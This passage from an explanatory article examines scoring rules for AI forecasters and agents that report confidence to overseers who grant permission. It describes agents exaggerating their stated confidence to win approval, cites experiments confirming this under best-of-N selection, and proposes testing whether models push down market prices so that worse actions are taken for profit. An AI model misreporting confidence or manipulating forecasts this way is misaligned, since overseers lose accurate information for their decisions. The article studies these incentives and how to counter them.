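The decision maker also has to keep using the announced rule when forecasts conflict. If one model predicts that a drug is deadly and another predicts that it is safe, using the more favourable forecast means ignoring the prediction that it is deadly. Hudson acknowledges that people may be unwilling to discard such information. With two forecasters, a decision maker whose preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition can average the forecasts instead. With three or more, one honest forecaster may not be able to outweigh several who understate how good the best action is.

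Zero-sum scoring also adds little when a model trains only on archived questions. The model can't affect the rival's score in that case, so subtracting it doesn't change which forecast is best. Hudson concedes in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* that the method is hard to use in a model's initial training, where its predictions have no effect. The method would have to come later, in training where forecasts affect real or simulated decisions.

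### The nearest tests with language models

No published experiment appears to have trained language models with zero-sum scores on conditional forecasts, or tested whether they give pessimistic forecasts for good actions to get a better score. The closest work, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), studies AI agents that state their confidence before asking permission to act. The agents are scored on this confidence with a proper scoring rule, but they also benefit from getting permission.

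Suppose a coding agent thinks a change has a 60% chance of working, and its overseer approves changes only when the stated confidence is at least 80%. Under the Brier score, claiming 80% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the agent's average penalty. If approval is worth more than 0.04 to the agent, it does best by exaggerating. Lovén and colleagues ran an experiment with "best-of-N" selection, which draws several answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They used 540 configurations, confirmed all five hypotheses they tested, and replicated the results on two more families of open-weight models. The experiment shows what happens when a developer selects answers by such a reward, but not whether a model would exaggerate without that selection.

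An overseer can sometimes make good decisions even when an agent overstates its confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show how to set the approval threshold. Suppose the overseer wants to approve every change with at least a 60% chance of working, and knows that permission is worth 0.04 points of score to the agent. The right threshold is then a reported 80%. An agent that believes the chance is 61% will claim 80%, because exaggerating lowers its expected score by 0.036, but one that believes it is 59% won't, because it would lose 0.044. Deducting 0.04 points for each approval would also make the agent's reports honest. Both methods require the overseer to know how much the agent values permission. If permission is worth more than 0.16 points, no threshold works, because an agent that believes the chance is slightly below 60% would be willing to claim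 even 100%.

Researchers could test conditional forecasts directly by adapting the set-up in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, where language models trade on prediction markets but nobody makes a decision based on the price. They could open one market for each of two possible actions, take the action with the higher price and cancel all trades in the other market. If they told some models more about the worse action than about the better one, they could see whether those models push down the price of the better action so that the worse one is taken and their knowledge of it earns them a profit.
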